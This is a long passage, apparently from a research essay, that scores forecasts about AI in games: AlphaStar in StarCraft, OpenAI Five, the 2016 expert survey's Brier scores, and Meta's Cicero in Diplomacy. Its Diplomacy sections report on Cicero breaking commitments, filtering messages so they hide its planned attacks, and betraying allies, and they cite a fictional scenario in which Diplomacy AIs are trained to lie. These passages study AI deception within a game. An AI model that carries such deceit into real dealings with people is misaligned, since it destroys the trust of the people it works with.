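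The samples were also small. Only 24 people answered the StarCraft question, so each phrasing drew about a dozen opinions.

### StarCraft before AlphaStar

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and command armies of dozens of units in real time, with most of the map hidden. DeepMind estimated that a player has about 10²⁶ possible actions at any moment, compared with about 200 legal moves in Go. In November 2016, a few months after the survey, DeepMind and Blizzard, the game's publisher, announced that they would work together on the game.

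Few dated StarCraft forecasts from before 2019 turn up, and none comes from a prediction website. The best is from Miles Brundage, who had questioned the claim that AlphaGo came a decade early. In January 2017 Brundage gave a 50% chance that a program would beat a professional by the end of 2018. He said the forecast was weak and that he had made it partly because it was interesting. He was more confident about Atari games, where he could extrapolate from a trend. In May 2016 he had predicted that the best program's median score would reach 190% to 250% of the human benchmark by the end of the year. One new result fell near the bottom of that range and another near the top.

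David Churchill, a computer scientist who ran a leading contest for StarCraft programs, was more cautious. In August 2017 he guessed that it would take five years for a program to beat a human, according to WIRED's *Google DeepMind AI Declares Galactic War on StarCraft* (2017). He added that many experts had said much the same about Go just before AlphaGo appeared.

In 2017, MIT Technology Review's *StarCraft pros are ready to battle AI* summed up professional players' attitude to the challenge as "Bring it on." That autumn a professional beat the existing programs 4–0 in Seoul, according to *Humans Are Still Better Than AI at StarCraft* (Kim and Lee, 2017). In 2018, a hand-coded program won Churchill's contest, ahead of two that used machine learning. Churchill told MIT Technology Review for *An old fashioned AI has won a StarCraft shootout* that programs were not "even close" to top professionals,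 which was true of the programs he had seen.

Even Oriol Vinyals, who led the work at DeepMind, said in March 2018 that he didn't know whether the program would be able to beat the best players. When somebody asked on 3 November whether it could play a match that day, he replied that it was "still a bit early in the research".

The program, AlphaStar, beat its first professional on 12 December 2018 and a stronger one a week later. Brundage's forecast had come true less than three weeks before its deadline. But DeepMind kept the matches secret until 24 January 2019, so anyone who scored the forecast on New Year's Day would have marked it wrong. Churchill had expected it to take 60 months, and it took 16, a wait ratio of about 0.27.

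### How AlphaStar learned

AlphaStar's neural network first learned to imitate human players by predicting what they had done in recorded games. It then improved by playing against other versions of itself. Simple self-play tends to cycle through strategies in StarCraft, as it does in Stratego, so DeepMind trained many versions together in what it called a league.

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe the final version of the method:

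1. Train a network on human games, and use it as the starting point for 12 agents.
2. Have three main agents, one for each of the game's three alien races, play against themselves and against earlier versions of the whole league. They play most often against the opponents that give them the most trouble.
3. Have three "main exploiters" play only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses.
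4. Have six "league exploiters" look for weaknesses shared by the whole league.
5. Regularly save a frozen copy of each agent as a future opponent, and sometimes return the exploiters to their starting point so that they look for something new.

Training took 44 days and produced almost 900 different opponents. In smaller experiments, the researchers removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. An agent trained by self-play alone had nearly the same rating as one that also practised against past versions, 1,519 against 1,540. But the first agent won only 46% of its games against the past version that was hardest for it to beat, compared with 71% for the second.

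Human games mattered far more. Without them, the rating fell to 149, below the 418 of the game's "very easy" built-in opponent. The agent that only imitated people was better than 84% of ranked players. In Go, by contrast, AlphaGo Zero had surpassed every human player without studying any human games. In StarCraft, an agent that tries random actions will almost never find the thousands of correct steps needed to, say, build an air force and use it well.

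### The January matches

The version that DeepMind revealed in January 2019 had trained in an earlier league for 14 days. It played only one race, Protoss, on one map. It beat Dario Wünsch (TLO), who normally played a different race, 5–0, and then beat Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa), a Protoss specialist, by the same score. MaNa seems to have finished 13th on the 2018 championship circuit, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*.

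Players soon objected that the contest had been unfair. AlphaStar received a list of all visible units and their properties rather than an image of the screen. It had access to every visible part of the map at once, while a human player has to keep moving a camera. It also gave commands directly, so it never misplaced a click.

The argument about speed was harder to settle. In the January announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind reported that the program averaged 277 actions a minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. DeepMind concluded that the program had won through better decisions, not faster clicking. Five days later, DeepMind added that rapid-fire keys had inflated TLO's figure and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

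Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, examined what the actions were for. In the second game, MaNa peaked at 615 actions a minute over five seconds, and AlphaStar at 495. But MaNa's peak came early in the game, when he was switching back and forth between his workers and his main building, which achieved very little. AlphaStar's came while it was directing individual units in the decisive battle. In 15 games between professionals, Korzekwa found no clear case of a person exceeding 400 to 450 useful actions a minute in combat. AlphaStar reached nearly 500 or more in every game it won against MaNa. Korzekwa had to judge by eye which actions belonged to combat, and said he was no expert on the game. Even so, the gap is large enough to make DeepMind's first explanation hard to accept.

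On the day of the announcement, MaNa played a live rematch against a new version that had to move a camera. He won by exploiting an obvious failure in how it managed its units. His win doesn't show how much the camera mattered, because the new version had trained for only seven days. It might also have shared a weakness with the earlier versions that MaNa had since had time to find.

### Grandmaster, and the survey's question

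DeepMind then entered AlphaStar anonymously in the game's ordinary online rankings. This version used a camera view and could play all three races. It could take at most 22 actions in five seconds, a limit TLO helped set. In DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* announcement (2019), TLO said that playing it felt "very fair".

In its last 90 ranked games, 30 with each race, AlphaStar won 25 as Protoss, 18 as Terran and 18 as Zerg. That placed it above 99.8% of ranked players and in the Grandmaster league, reserved for the top 200 in each region. Fortune's headline, *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game StarCraft 2* (2019), was accurate, since "nearly everyone" did not include the very best players. Most opponents did not know they were facing a program, so they could not study it and return with a plan. MaNa said he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

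The survey's StarCraft milestone required a program to win at least half its games against the best human players, "given a video of the screen". The last condition is easy to miss in the published paper, where the description breaks off after "at least 50".

| Reading of the StarCraft question | Year reached | Signed error | Wait ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beats a strong professional | 2018 | −3 | 0.4 |
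| Reaches Grandmaster with limits on speed and vision | 2019 | −2 | 0.6 |
| Beats the best players half the time from video of the screen | not publicly by 2026 | at least +5 | at least 2.0 |

The researchers were therefore too pessimistic if beating a professional is enough, but too optimistic if the question is taken literally. The definition of "feasible" can also be read as requiring only that a laboratory could build such a program within a year. Korzekwa got the impression from people who knew more about machine learning that learning from the screen was achievable.

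A commenter on the later scoring of the survey went further, arguing that AlphaStar could have beaten anyone if DeepMind had removed the speed limit. Experiments by Vinyals and colleagues give some reason to doubt this. In a simplified version of the training, removing the limit lowered the agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,392, possibly because the agent practised fast fighting at the expense of strategy. Longer training might have made up for that. By 2026 a leading laboratory could very likely meet the condition within a year, but nobody seems to have shown when this became true.

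The forecasts made after AlphaStar's first wins erred in the other direction. Early in 2019 Korzekwa asked 20 friends and colleagues when a program would be clearly better than the best players while using only the screen and playing at human-level speed. The median answer was two years, which gives a signed error of at least +5 and a wait ratio of at least 3.5. Forecasters on Metaculus did better with an easier question, *When will an AI defeat one of the top-10 StarCraft 2 players?* (2019). Their final forecast correctly predicted that this would not happen by 30 November 2023. DeepMind had little left to prove in StarCraft after 2019, which a forecast based on the rate of technical progress would not have taken into account.

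### Dota 2

The survey did not include Dota 2, a battle game between teams of five that also combines hidden information with real-time play. OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, lost to professionals in 2018 even in a simplified version of the game, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1*. In April 2019 the program beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0.

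OpenAI Five had learned entirely by playing against itself. But the match allowed only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters, and the program received the state of the game as data instead of processing the screen image. OpenAI Five therefore beat the best team at a simplified game, while AlphaStar played the full game but did not beat the best players. Either result could be used to judge a forecast that machines would "win at esports by 2019" right or wrong.

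### Scoring the survey

Levermore calculated the survey's Brier score of 0.21 in a February 2023 analysis for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. The surveyed researchers' answers implied that AI would have achieved about nine of the 32 tasks by then, and Levermore counted ten.

To test whether the researchers had been too optimistic or too pessimistic overall, Levermore lengthened or shortened all their predicted waiting times and scored the forecasts again.

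| Version of the forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Every wait 1.5 times as long | 0.26 |
| Every wait 1.2 times as long | 0.25 |
| As given | 0.21 |
| Every wait 1.2 times shorter | 0.24 |
| Every wait 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 |
| Forecasts shuffled among the tasks | 0.31 |

The researchers' timing was thus about right on average, and they had some idea which tasks would come first. One commenter pointed out that their score was only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to everything. Levermore replied that choosing at random among 10%, 50% and 90% would have scored 0.36.

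Levermore also judged that AI had moved faster than expected in writing and coding, and slower in games and robotics. The medians support this. Seven of the tasks involved playing games well (the seventh was to play a randomly chosen computer game as well as a novice after ten minutes). With Levermore's method of rounding, the researchers expected 2.7 of the seven to be done by then, but only poker was.

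Yet the seven game forecasts have a Brier score of just 0.11, compared with 0.24 for the other 25. The researchers had given only a 10% or 50% chance to most of the game milestones that were late, so the squared error for each was 0.01 or 0.25. The errors were larger for several language and coding tasks, at 0.81 each, because the researchers had given them a 10% chance and AI then achieved them.

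Levermore had at first counted StarCraft as achieved, then changed the verdict in March after a reader objected that AlphaStar had not beaten the very best players. The best evidence that it could beat them was a set of games against Serral, one of the world's top players. AlphaStar won about two-thirds of them, but Serral was playing under heavy restrictions. The change did not affect the Brier score, because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the task is achieved. The score's rise from 0.19 to 0.21 that month came entirely from another task, explaining a program's moves in a game, which Levermore now counted as achieved.

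Disputes over the 10% forecasts matter much more. In March 2020 DeepMind announced that its program Agent57 had beaten the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games in a standard test set. Grace (2020), in *Atari early*, considered whether this met the survey's condition. Professional testers had set the benchmark for at least 49 of the games, and the program apparently used no game-specific knowledge. There are hundreds of Atari games, but researchers had picked 50 of the 57 at random from a list of 123, so success on them suggests that a similar program could master the rest. Grace concluded that the task was more likely than not already feasible, six years before the date by which the surveyed researchers gave it an even chance, but Levermore counted it as not achieved.

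If Grace is right, the survey's Brier score rises to 0.24. Readers of Rethink Priorities' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* also argued that AI could already write a good school history essay, which Levermore had counted as not achieved. If both objections are accepted, the score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to every question. The survey's good result therefore depends on two debatable judgments out of 32.

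The broadest objection was that Levermore had checked what laboratories had done, while the survey was about what they could do. The clearest example is Angry Birds, a game in which players knock down towers of blocks with a catapult. The surveyed researchers gave AI a 90% chance of beating the best human players within six years. Levermore thought this had not happened mostly because no major laboratory had seriously tried. Levermore guessed that if the top laboratories had tried a year earlier, they would have had a 40% to 50% chance of achieving two of four neglected tasks: Angry Birds, Go with limited practice, Atari after 20 minutes' training, and folding laundry.

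### The other tasks in December 2026

The table counts only public demonstrations. Several of the tasks marked as not shown may have been feasible for years.

| Task | Even-chance year | Status in December 2026 | Signed error | Wait ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Series of Poker | 2019 | met in 2019, with some doubt | 0 | 1.0 |
| Angry Birds | 2020 | not publicly shown | at least +6 | at least 2.5 |
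| Half of Atari games after 20 minutes | 2021 | no clear public result | at least +5 | at least 2.0 |
| Telephone banking | 2022 | probably feasible, no public comparison | at least +4 if not met | at least 1.7 if not met |
| Go with limited practice | 2024 or 2025 | not publicly shown | at least +1.5 | at least 1.2 |
| All Atari games | 2026 | met in 2020, on Grace's reading | −6 | 0.4 |

The poker verdict relies on Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player hold'em. Grace noted that the World Series includes several kinds of poker. A commenter on her article added that World Series tables seat nine or ten, and that such programs don't take extra money from weak players as a professional would. But luck matters so much in a tournament that a player can win without being the best in the world, so "well enough to win" is a fairly low standard, and Pluribus probably met it.

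The Angry Birds milestone remained undecided for so long that the organisers of an annual contest for programs that play the game cited the survey as a reason to do better. In October 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus was that the milestone would be reached in May 2026. No public result seems to have settled it since.

Telephone banking is harder to judge than any of the games. To meet the survey's definition, a system must serve customers as well as human operators do "without annoying customers more than humans", including with unusual requests. AI systems of 2026 can hold a fluent conversation by voice and operate other software, so a leading laboratory could very probably build such a system within a year. But no bank seems to have published a comparison of how much human operators and AI systems annoy customers. The researchers gave a 90% chance that AI would meet this standard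 by 2026, but there may never be an agreed date against which to score their forecast.

### The later rounds

Grace repeated the survey in summer 2022 with the same wording. Of the 740 respondents, only 45 had taken part before. A third round followed in autumn 2023. Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) compares the 2022 medians with those from 2016.

| Task | Even-chance year, 2016 survey | Even-chance year, 2022 survey |
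|---|---|---|
| World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 |
| Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 |
| StarCraft | 2021 | 2025 |
| Half of Atari games after 20 minutes | 2021 | 2027 |
| Telephone banking | 2022 | 2027 |
| Go with limited practice | 2024 or 2025 | 2032 |
| All Atari games | 2026 | 2027 |

All seven dates moved later. For the unmet tasks, this was partly a sensible response to the evidence. The poker forecast is much harder to defend. Pluribus had beaten professionals three years earlier, yet the new respondents thought the milestone was still five years away. The 2016 respondents had expected it in three years.

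Respondents may have assumed that a question about the future could not refer to something AI had already done. To check this, Alexander looked at five tasks that AI had not achieved when the survey closed. ChatGPT achieved them about three months later, according to the judges he consulted. The median forecasts for those tasks were between four and ten years.

Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for a task of medium difficulty, regardless of when they are asked. That would have moved the typical forecast date six years later between 2016 and 2022, compared with no change if respondents had held to particular dates. The median shift across the 32 tasks was three years. The 2016 researchers' accuracy may therefore be partly luck, because "five to ten years" happened to be a good answer for many tasks in 2016 and a bad one in 2022.

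## Diplomacy and other games of negotiation and bluffing, 2017 to 2026

In full-press Diplomacy, players negotiate in private before every move, so the game seemed to require persuasion, unlike chess, Go, poker and StarCraft. In August 2021 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo forecast that programs would play it as well as human experts in 2025. Meta announced its Diplomacy program, Cicero, in November 2022, about three years earlier than he had forecast. Later experiments suggest that Cicero won mostly through its moves rather than its negotiation, which makes it harder to say what the forecast got wrong.

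### Why Diplomacy looked so hard

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player who captures 18 wins. Each turn, the players negotiate and then give one order to each of their armies and fleets.

All units in Diplomacy are equally strong, so a unit needs support from another unit to drive an enemy out of its territory. One supporting unit is enough if nobody supports the defender, and it may belong to another player. Since the powers start out roughly equal, a player who wants to grow needs allies. But promises are not binding and only one player can win outright, so allies have good reason to betray each other sooner or later.

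Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* why the methods that had worked in other games were not enough. The guarantee that makes self-play so effective in two-player poker doesn't extend to games that involve cooperation, where a program may learn habits that make no sense to human allies. The Meta team had seen this happen in Diplomacy without messages. A self-play program that was superhuman in two-player versions did poorly against several people because it didn't act as they expected an ally to.

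Language adds to the problem. "Deal or No Deal", a 2017 paper by Mike Lewis, who later worked on Cicero, and his colleagues, described programs that learned to bargain in English over how to divide a few objects. Self-play helped such programs get better deals, but their language became impossible for people to understand. The task was also much simpler than Diplomacy, with one partner and a short conversation. Cicero sent and received an average of 292 messages per game. Each message it sent had to fit the position on the board, its plans and everything the two players had already told each other.

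Programs that negotiate in Diplomacy go back to the 1980s. Wongkamjan and colleagues list several, including Albert (2009) and DipBlue (2015), that used a formal language with set expressions for proposing alliances and moves. These programs could not chat with ordinary players. The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, a yearly contest in which programs mostly exchange structured offers, added Diplomacy in 2017. In the first two years of the Diplomacy contest, no entrant did significantly better than a program that didn't negotiate. Most other Diplomacy research in the years before Cicero left out messages between players.

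### Two forecasts with dates

The best-documented forecast is in *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), a year-by-year story about the future of AI published on 6 August 2021. Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, tried to make the story as realistic as he could. In the entry for 2025, he wrote that "AIs can now play Diplomacy as well as human experts."

In *What 2026 looks like*, developers achieve this by making a giant model trained on text, images and video part of a larger system, then training the whole system by trial and error. They also have it play large numbers of people, on a new website that attracts a million players, so that it doesn't adapt only to other AIs. Kokotajlo gave no probability for any of this and expected reality to diverge quickly from the story, so 2025 is best read as a central guess.

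signed error = 2022 − 2025 = −3 years

wait ratio = (2022 − 2021) / (2025 − 2021) = 0.25

Counting in whole years makes the ratio look a little worse than it was. Meta announced Cicero on 22 November 2022, 1.3 years after Kokotajlo published the story. The middle of 2025 was 3.9 years after publication, so the more exact ratio is about 0.33.

Kokotajlo later acknowledged in a comment that Diplomacy "happened faster than I expected", and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists the forecast among the few things his story got wrong. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 of the story's predictions for 2022 to 2024 and finds 19 completely correct. It judges that he slightly underestimated AI's abilities, which is consistent with the Diplomacy error. It doesn't grade the Diplomacy forecast, which was for 2025.

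The other dated forecast comes from Noam Brown, who built the poker programs Libratus and Pluribus before working on Cicero. In the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *AI learns the art of Diplomacy* (2022), Brown recalls thinking, when the project began in 2019, that success would take a decade. An AI that could talk strategy with people and build trust "seemed like science fiction".

| Forecast for Diplomacy | Made | Year named | Signed error | Wait ratio |
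|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown, as recalled in 2022 | 2019 | 2029 | −7 | 0.3 |
| Kokotajlo | 2021 | 2025 | −3 | 0.25 |

Brown's forecast is weaker evidence, because he reported it after he had succeeded. People who have just solved a problem may remember it as looking harder than it did. Still, he was in a good position to judge, and he spent three years on a project he apparently expected to take ten.

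Other reactions can't be scored as forecasts. Meta's 2022 announcement said that Diplomacy had been viewed for decades as a "near-impossible grand challenge", but did not name anyone who had held this view or given a date. A blogger admitted in *On the Diplomacy AI*, a detailed critique of Cicero, that he had made no forecast. He guessed that he would have called Diplomacy hard in the abstract, but would have been much less sceptical if told the format of the games. One of his readers thought they might have given a 30% to 45% chance of success if asked a few weeks before the announcement. Both already knew the result when they made these guesses.

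The evidence that people misjudged Diplomacy therefore consists of two forecasts, one of them recalled from memory. In 1989, by comparison, 43 people in Edmonton answered the same question about chess.

### How Cicero connects its words to its plans

Cicero has one part that plans moves and another that writes messages. The part that writes messages is a language model with 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), small even by the standards of 2022. The researchers first trained it on text from the internet, then on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 games on the website webDiplomacy.

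A model trained only to imitate these messages would write like a typical player, good or bad, with no particular aim. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore labelled each message in the training data with an "intent", meaning the orders that the sender and recipient would most likely give if the conversation ended there. They inferred the intents with a separate model, trained on situations in which the players seemed to have been truthful. The orders that players went on to give would have been unreliable labels, because players lie and change their minds. The language model then learned what people write when they have certain moves in mind. If the plan is for England to support France's move into Burgundy, it asks England for that support.

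During a game, Cicero goes through these steps:

1. Predict each player's orders from the board and the conversations so far, based on what people have done in similar situations.
2. Adjust the predictions to allow for what would benefit each player.
3. Choose the orders for its own units that do best against the predicted orders.
4. For the player it is about to write to, consider the orders that this player might plausibly give, and pick the ones that would help Cicero most.
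5. Write several possible messages that fit both sets of orders.
6. Discard messages that look nonsensical, contradict the plan or reveal too much, and send one of the rest.
7. Repeat the process after every message sent or received, and submit the latest orders when time runs out.

The second step is there because a program that only imitates people is easy to deceive. Meta gives the example of a player who thanks the program for agreeing to move its unit out of Paris, when it has agreed to nothing. In past games, players wrote such messages only after a real agreement, and the unit then usually moved. The program might therefore move its unit out of Paris too.

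Cicero avoids this with a planning method called piKL. It assumes that each player wants good results but also tends to act as people normally do in that situation. A simplified version of the rule for a single player is:

new probability of an order ∝ human-like probability × e^(value / λ)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and λ (lambda) sets how closely the prediction follows human habits. Suppose England has promised to withdraw a fleet, and people who write such messages withdraw 80% of the time and attack 20%. Suppose also that attacking would be worth 0.1 more to England than withdrawing.

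| λ | Predicted chance that England attacks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22% |
| 0.1 | 40% |
| 0.02 | 97% |

The higher λ is, the more weight Cicero gives to the promise over England's interests when predicting what England will do. The actual calculation repeats this weighing many times for both players, because the value of an attack depends on what the other side does. Cicero uses a lower λ for its own orders than for other players', so its orders can depart more freely from what its messages suggested.

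Bakhtin and colleagues show the effect in a position where Cicero, playing France, has offered England a truce. When England agreed and asked France to withdraw its fleet, Cicero predicted an 85% chance that England would withdraw too, and withdrew the fleet. When England's reply was hostile, Cicero predicted an attack with about 90% probability and stayed to defend. In a third version, England asked France to move its armies out of Kiel and Holland. Cicero withdrew the fleet but kept the armies near the coast, because moving them would have left it too exposed.

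Cicero also has to account for private conversations. If it agrees with Austria to attack Turkey, it has to predict Turkey's orders as if Turkey knew nothing about the plan. Other players may be making secret arrangements of their own, so Cicero samples 1,000 combinations of orders and gives more weight to those that fit together as coordinated play.

Cicero learned to estimate the value of a position through self-play without messages, because simulating conversations would have taken too much computation. A penalty discouraged it from straying too far from human behaviour. The researchers relied on records of human games to capture the effects of negotiation indirectly, since people's orders already reflect what they have agreed.

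The filters in the sixth step caught many of the language model's mistakes, but not all. In tests, one group of filters detected 83% of nonsensical messages, and another caught 65% of messages that contradicted the plan. A third estimated how each message would affect Cicero's prospects, and was meant to stop the program from telling a player which of their territories it was about to attack. This was a danger because Cicero's messages reflected the moves it planned to make. In 62% of comparisons, expert players preferred messages that passed this filter to messages it rejected.

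Cicero was largely honest when it wrote a message, though it could change its plans afterwards. But in Kokotajlo's story, developers train the Diplomacy AIs to lie, and they often do when players ask whether the AIs will betray them.

### Forty games in a blitz league

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league on webDiplomacy. The league allowed five minutes for each round of negotiation so that players could finish a game in two hours. All the players were anonymous, and nobody told Cicero's 82 opponents that a program was playing. One player mentioned in a chat after a game that an account might be a bot, but no messages during the games suggested that anyone had noticed.

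Cicero's average score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its opponents. Meta reported this as more than double the human average, which is correct but slightly flattering. The scores in a seven-player game add up to 100%, so every point that Cicero gained also lowered the average of the other six:

average of the other six players = (100 − 25.8) / 6 ≈ 12.4%

If all seven were equally good, each would average 100/7, or 14.3%. Cicero scored 1.8 times that.

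Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won a tournament with 21 participants. These are strong results, but a ranking among 19 regular players in one league is weak evidence of how Cicero would do against the world's best players.

Bakhtin and colleagues described some of Cicero's limits. It modeled messages only in terms of the orders for the current turn, and did not consider how they might affect its relationship with a player later in the game. It could not plan when to reveal information, ask a question or explain its actions. The researchers suspected that time pressure had helped hide its mistakes, and suggested longer negotiations as a harder test.

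### Did Cicero win by talking?

Jonathan Gratch, who studies negotiation programs at the University of Southern California, called the work impressive but wondered how much the dialogue had contributed. Experts had judged about 10% of Cicero's messages inconsistent with its plan or with the board, which suggested to him that the program was "saying a lot of crap". That figure is probably too high for the messages people received, because the experts rated them before filtering. Even so, the experts considered only 37% of the messages better than an average player's.

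Wongkamjan and colleagues first tested how much communication helps Cicero by having it play 180 games against itself. In each game, three of the seven copies could send messages and the other four stayed silent. The three wrote normally in a third of the games, could send only statements about moves in another third, and sent random messages from old human games in the rest. Statements about moves helped most, but they gained a player only about 0.2 supply centres more than random messages did, with a margin of error from −0.5 to +0.9. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia gained a player 2.8 centres.

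Copies of Cicero choose moves in the same way, so they may gain little from talking to each other. The researchers therefore ran another 24 games with people, recruited from Diplomacy forums and paid at least $70 per game. Each game had two to four people, and copies of Cicero filled the remaining places. Each round of negotiation lasted ten minutes, twice as long as in Meta's league. The human players knew they would face a program but not which opponents it controlled.

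Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Copies of the program held 99 of the 168 places, so if Cicero and the people had been equally skilled, it would have been expected to win about 14 games, and its chance of winning 20 or more would have been about 1%. Cicero also averaged more supply centres than people did with each of the seven powers. The gap was largest for Austria, with 7.9 against 1.0, and smallest for Italy, with 4.1 against 3.9. Wongkamjan and colleagues think people did almost as well as Cicero with Italy because it requires careful coordination of armies and fleets.

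People were much better at persuasion, measured by how often another player replaced a planned order with one suggested in a message. The table shows the success rates.

| Who tried to persuade whom | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% |

Cicero partly made up for its low success rate by writing more. About 8% of messages, whether from people or from Cicero, were attempts to persuade. People received 6,960 messages from Cicero and 2,276 from each other, which gives a rough count of successes:

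Cicero to people: 6,960 × 0.08 × 0.109 ≈ 61

people to people: 2,276 × 0.08 × 0.211 ≈ 38

The totals show that a program can have a considerable effect on people even if its attempts to persuade them fail nine times out of ten. There were more copies of Cicero than people, so the totals can't be used to judge whether Cicero was more persuasive than the people were.

Cicero's low success rate may also have had less to do with its arguments than with the players' distrust of a machine. People suspected a lie in 14.4% of the messages they received from Cicero and in 7.1% of those from other people. The suspicion seems to have been misplaced. Cicero broke about 0.8% of its commitments to people, as a share of the messages it sent them, while people broke 1.5% of theirs to each other. (The automatic method for finding broken commitments was unreliable, however, and about half of the cases it flagged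 were false alarms.)

People also lied more to Cicero than to each other, marking 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies and 45 of their messages to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues divide both numbers by all the messages that people sent and get 3.7% and 0.6%, a sixfold difference. But people sent more than twice as many messages to Cicero as to each other. They marked about 5.3% of their messages to Cicero as lies and about 2.0% of their messages to each other, which is less than a threefold difference.

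The evidence is less clear on how well the players could tell which opponents were programs. The researchers used an F-score, which combines the share of programs a player finds with the share of the player's accusations that are right, and has a maximum of 1. The average rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end, and the researchers concluded that people could reliably identify Cicero. But roughly two-thirds of each person's opponents were copies of Cicero, so if the score was the usual one for detecting programs, a player who accused every opponent would also have scored about 0.8. The steady rise during the games is better evidence than the final score that the players were learning something.

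*On the Diplomacy AI* gives almost the opposite explanation for Cicero's success and attributes it largely to the program's messages. The blogger studied a video of one person playing six copies of Cicero and thought its tactics were mediocre and its strategy poor. In online Diplomacy, people write at length to players they want as allies and go quiet before they attack, so a sudden silence is a warning. Cicero could write detailed replies to all six opponents throughout the game, even those it was about to betray.

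His verdict on Cicero's tactics rests on a single game, and the 24 games are better evidence. But his point about silence is good, and the persuasion figures don't rule it out, because they don't include friendly messages that keep a neighbour from planning an attack. Having a silent Cicero play against people who can talk to one another could settle the question, but Wongkamjan and colleagues tested silent copies only against other copies. Their results make it likely that Cicero's moves mattered more than its words, but they don't show that the words were useless against people.

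### Other conditions that favoured the program

*On the Diplomacy AI* also argues that the league suited Cicero unusually well. Turns lasted five minutes, which is very little time for a person to talk to six others and plan a move, but ample for a computer. Players were anonymous, so people could not learn the program's weaknesses. The games also always ended after the game year 1908, which many players failed to plan for.

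Anonymity also helped protect Cicero from betrayal. Human players often retaliate when an ally betrays them, sometimes for the rest of the game, and fear of this keeps other players honest. Cicero hardly retaliated at all and kept trying to improve its position, but its opponents didn't know that, so they treated it as cautiously as they would a person. Cicero benefited from their fear of revenge without having to sacrifice its own interests to take it. If people knew which player was the program, they could betray it whenever it suited them. The person in the video began to exploit its lack of retaliation once he started asking himself what a bot would do.

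The blogger did not expect Cicero to do well at the world championship, with full-length negotiations. Kokotajlo went further when Collier asked him about his forecast in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). He said Cicero "was kind of cheating" because it only matched people who didn't know they were playing an AI. As he recalled, Meta kept it anonymous because players who knew could have talked it into giving up everything.

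The 24 games are evidence against this. The players knew that programs were taking part, some had played Cicero before, and Cicero still won most of the time. People also succeeded less often in persuading Cicero than in persuading each other. But the players didn't know for certain which opponents were programs, the negotiations were short, and the games ended after a fixed number of turns. Nobody seems to have published a test in which experts had days to negotiate with a player they knew to be Cicero.

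### Was the forecast wrong about AI or about Diplomacy?

Kokotajlo forecast that AIs would play as well as human experts, without requiring that they also persuade people as well as experts do. Cicero's weakness as a negotiator therefore doesn't change the year in which the milestone was reached.

| Reading of "play as well as human experts" | Year reached | Signed error | Wait ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
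| Does very well in an anonymous blitz league | 2022 | −3 | 0.25 |
| Beats people who know that programs are playing | by 2024 | −1 or earlier | 0.75 or less |
| Beats top players in games with long negotiations | not publicly by 2026 | at least +1 | at least 1.25 |
| Also persuades people as well as experts do | not publicly by 2026 | at least +1 | at least 1.25 |

The first or second reading is closest to his words. The third is also reasonable, since the most serious players often prefer long negotiations. Language models in 2026 could probably write far better messages than Cicero's small model did, but this alone doesn't show they would win.

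The method Kokotajlo described suggests that his forecast was off by three years mostly because Diplomacy was easier than he had assumed, rather than because AI progressed faster than he expected. He thought the program would need a giant general-purpose model and practice against huge numbers of people. Meta instead used a small language model, records of old games, a planning algorithm and a set of filters, all designed or adapted for this one game. Kokotajlo commented that the success had come "in a less generalizeable way" than he had expected. Critics of the idea that AI advances mainly through larger models made a similar point, and the blogger largely agreed with them that Meta's method was more informative than its timing.

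The choice of format also made the task easier, because most messages in a five-minute negotiation are short and concern the next few moves, which Cicero's intents could represent. The deep understanding of other people that Meta's announcement called essential may matter more in longer games.

In the story's entry for 2026, developers use the technology from Diplomacy to build AI assistants that can finally carry out useful tasks. Kokotajlo told Collier in 2026 that assistants had arrived roughly on time, but that he had been "totally wrong" about the route. Developers had trained them on mathematics, programming and web research, and games had played little part. Simon and Newell had expected a chess champion to arrive along with other signs of machine intelligence. Kokotajlo made a more specific version of the same assumption, but AI succeeded at Diplomacy earlier than he had predicted,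 and that success led to almost no further progress.

### Language models against each other

By 2023, researchers were also setting general-purpose language models against each other in social games without training them specifically for those games. Larger public contests followed in 2025 and 2026. In Diplomacy, seven models each play one power and negotiate in English. Such contests can show which models keep their promises or form the strongest alliances. Because no people take part, the results don't show whether any model would beat a person, and the winner may only be the best of seven weak players.

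The same is true of Game Arena, a site for competitions between AI models run by Kaggle, Google's data science competition platform. In early 2026 the site added poker and Werewolf, a game in which a few players are secretly werewolves and the others try to identify them through discussion and vote them out. Werewolf tests lying and detecting lies more directly than Diplomacy does, since the werewolves have to deceive the others to survive. Poker at least allows an indirect comparison, because specialised programs that compute equilibrium strategies have been stronger than the best professionals at the two-player game since 2017.

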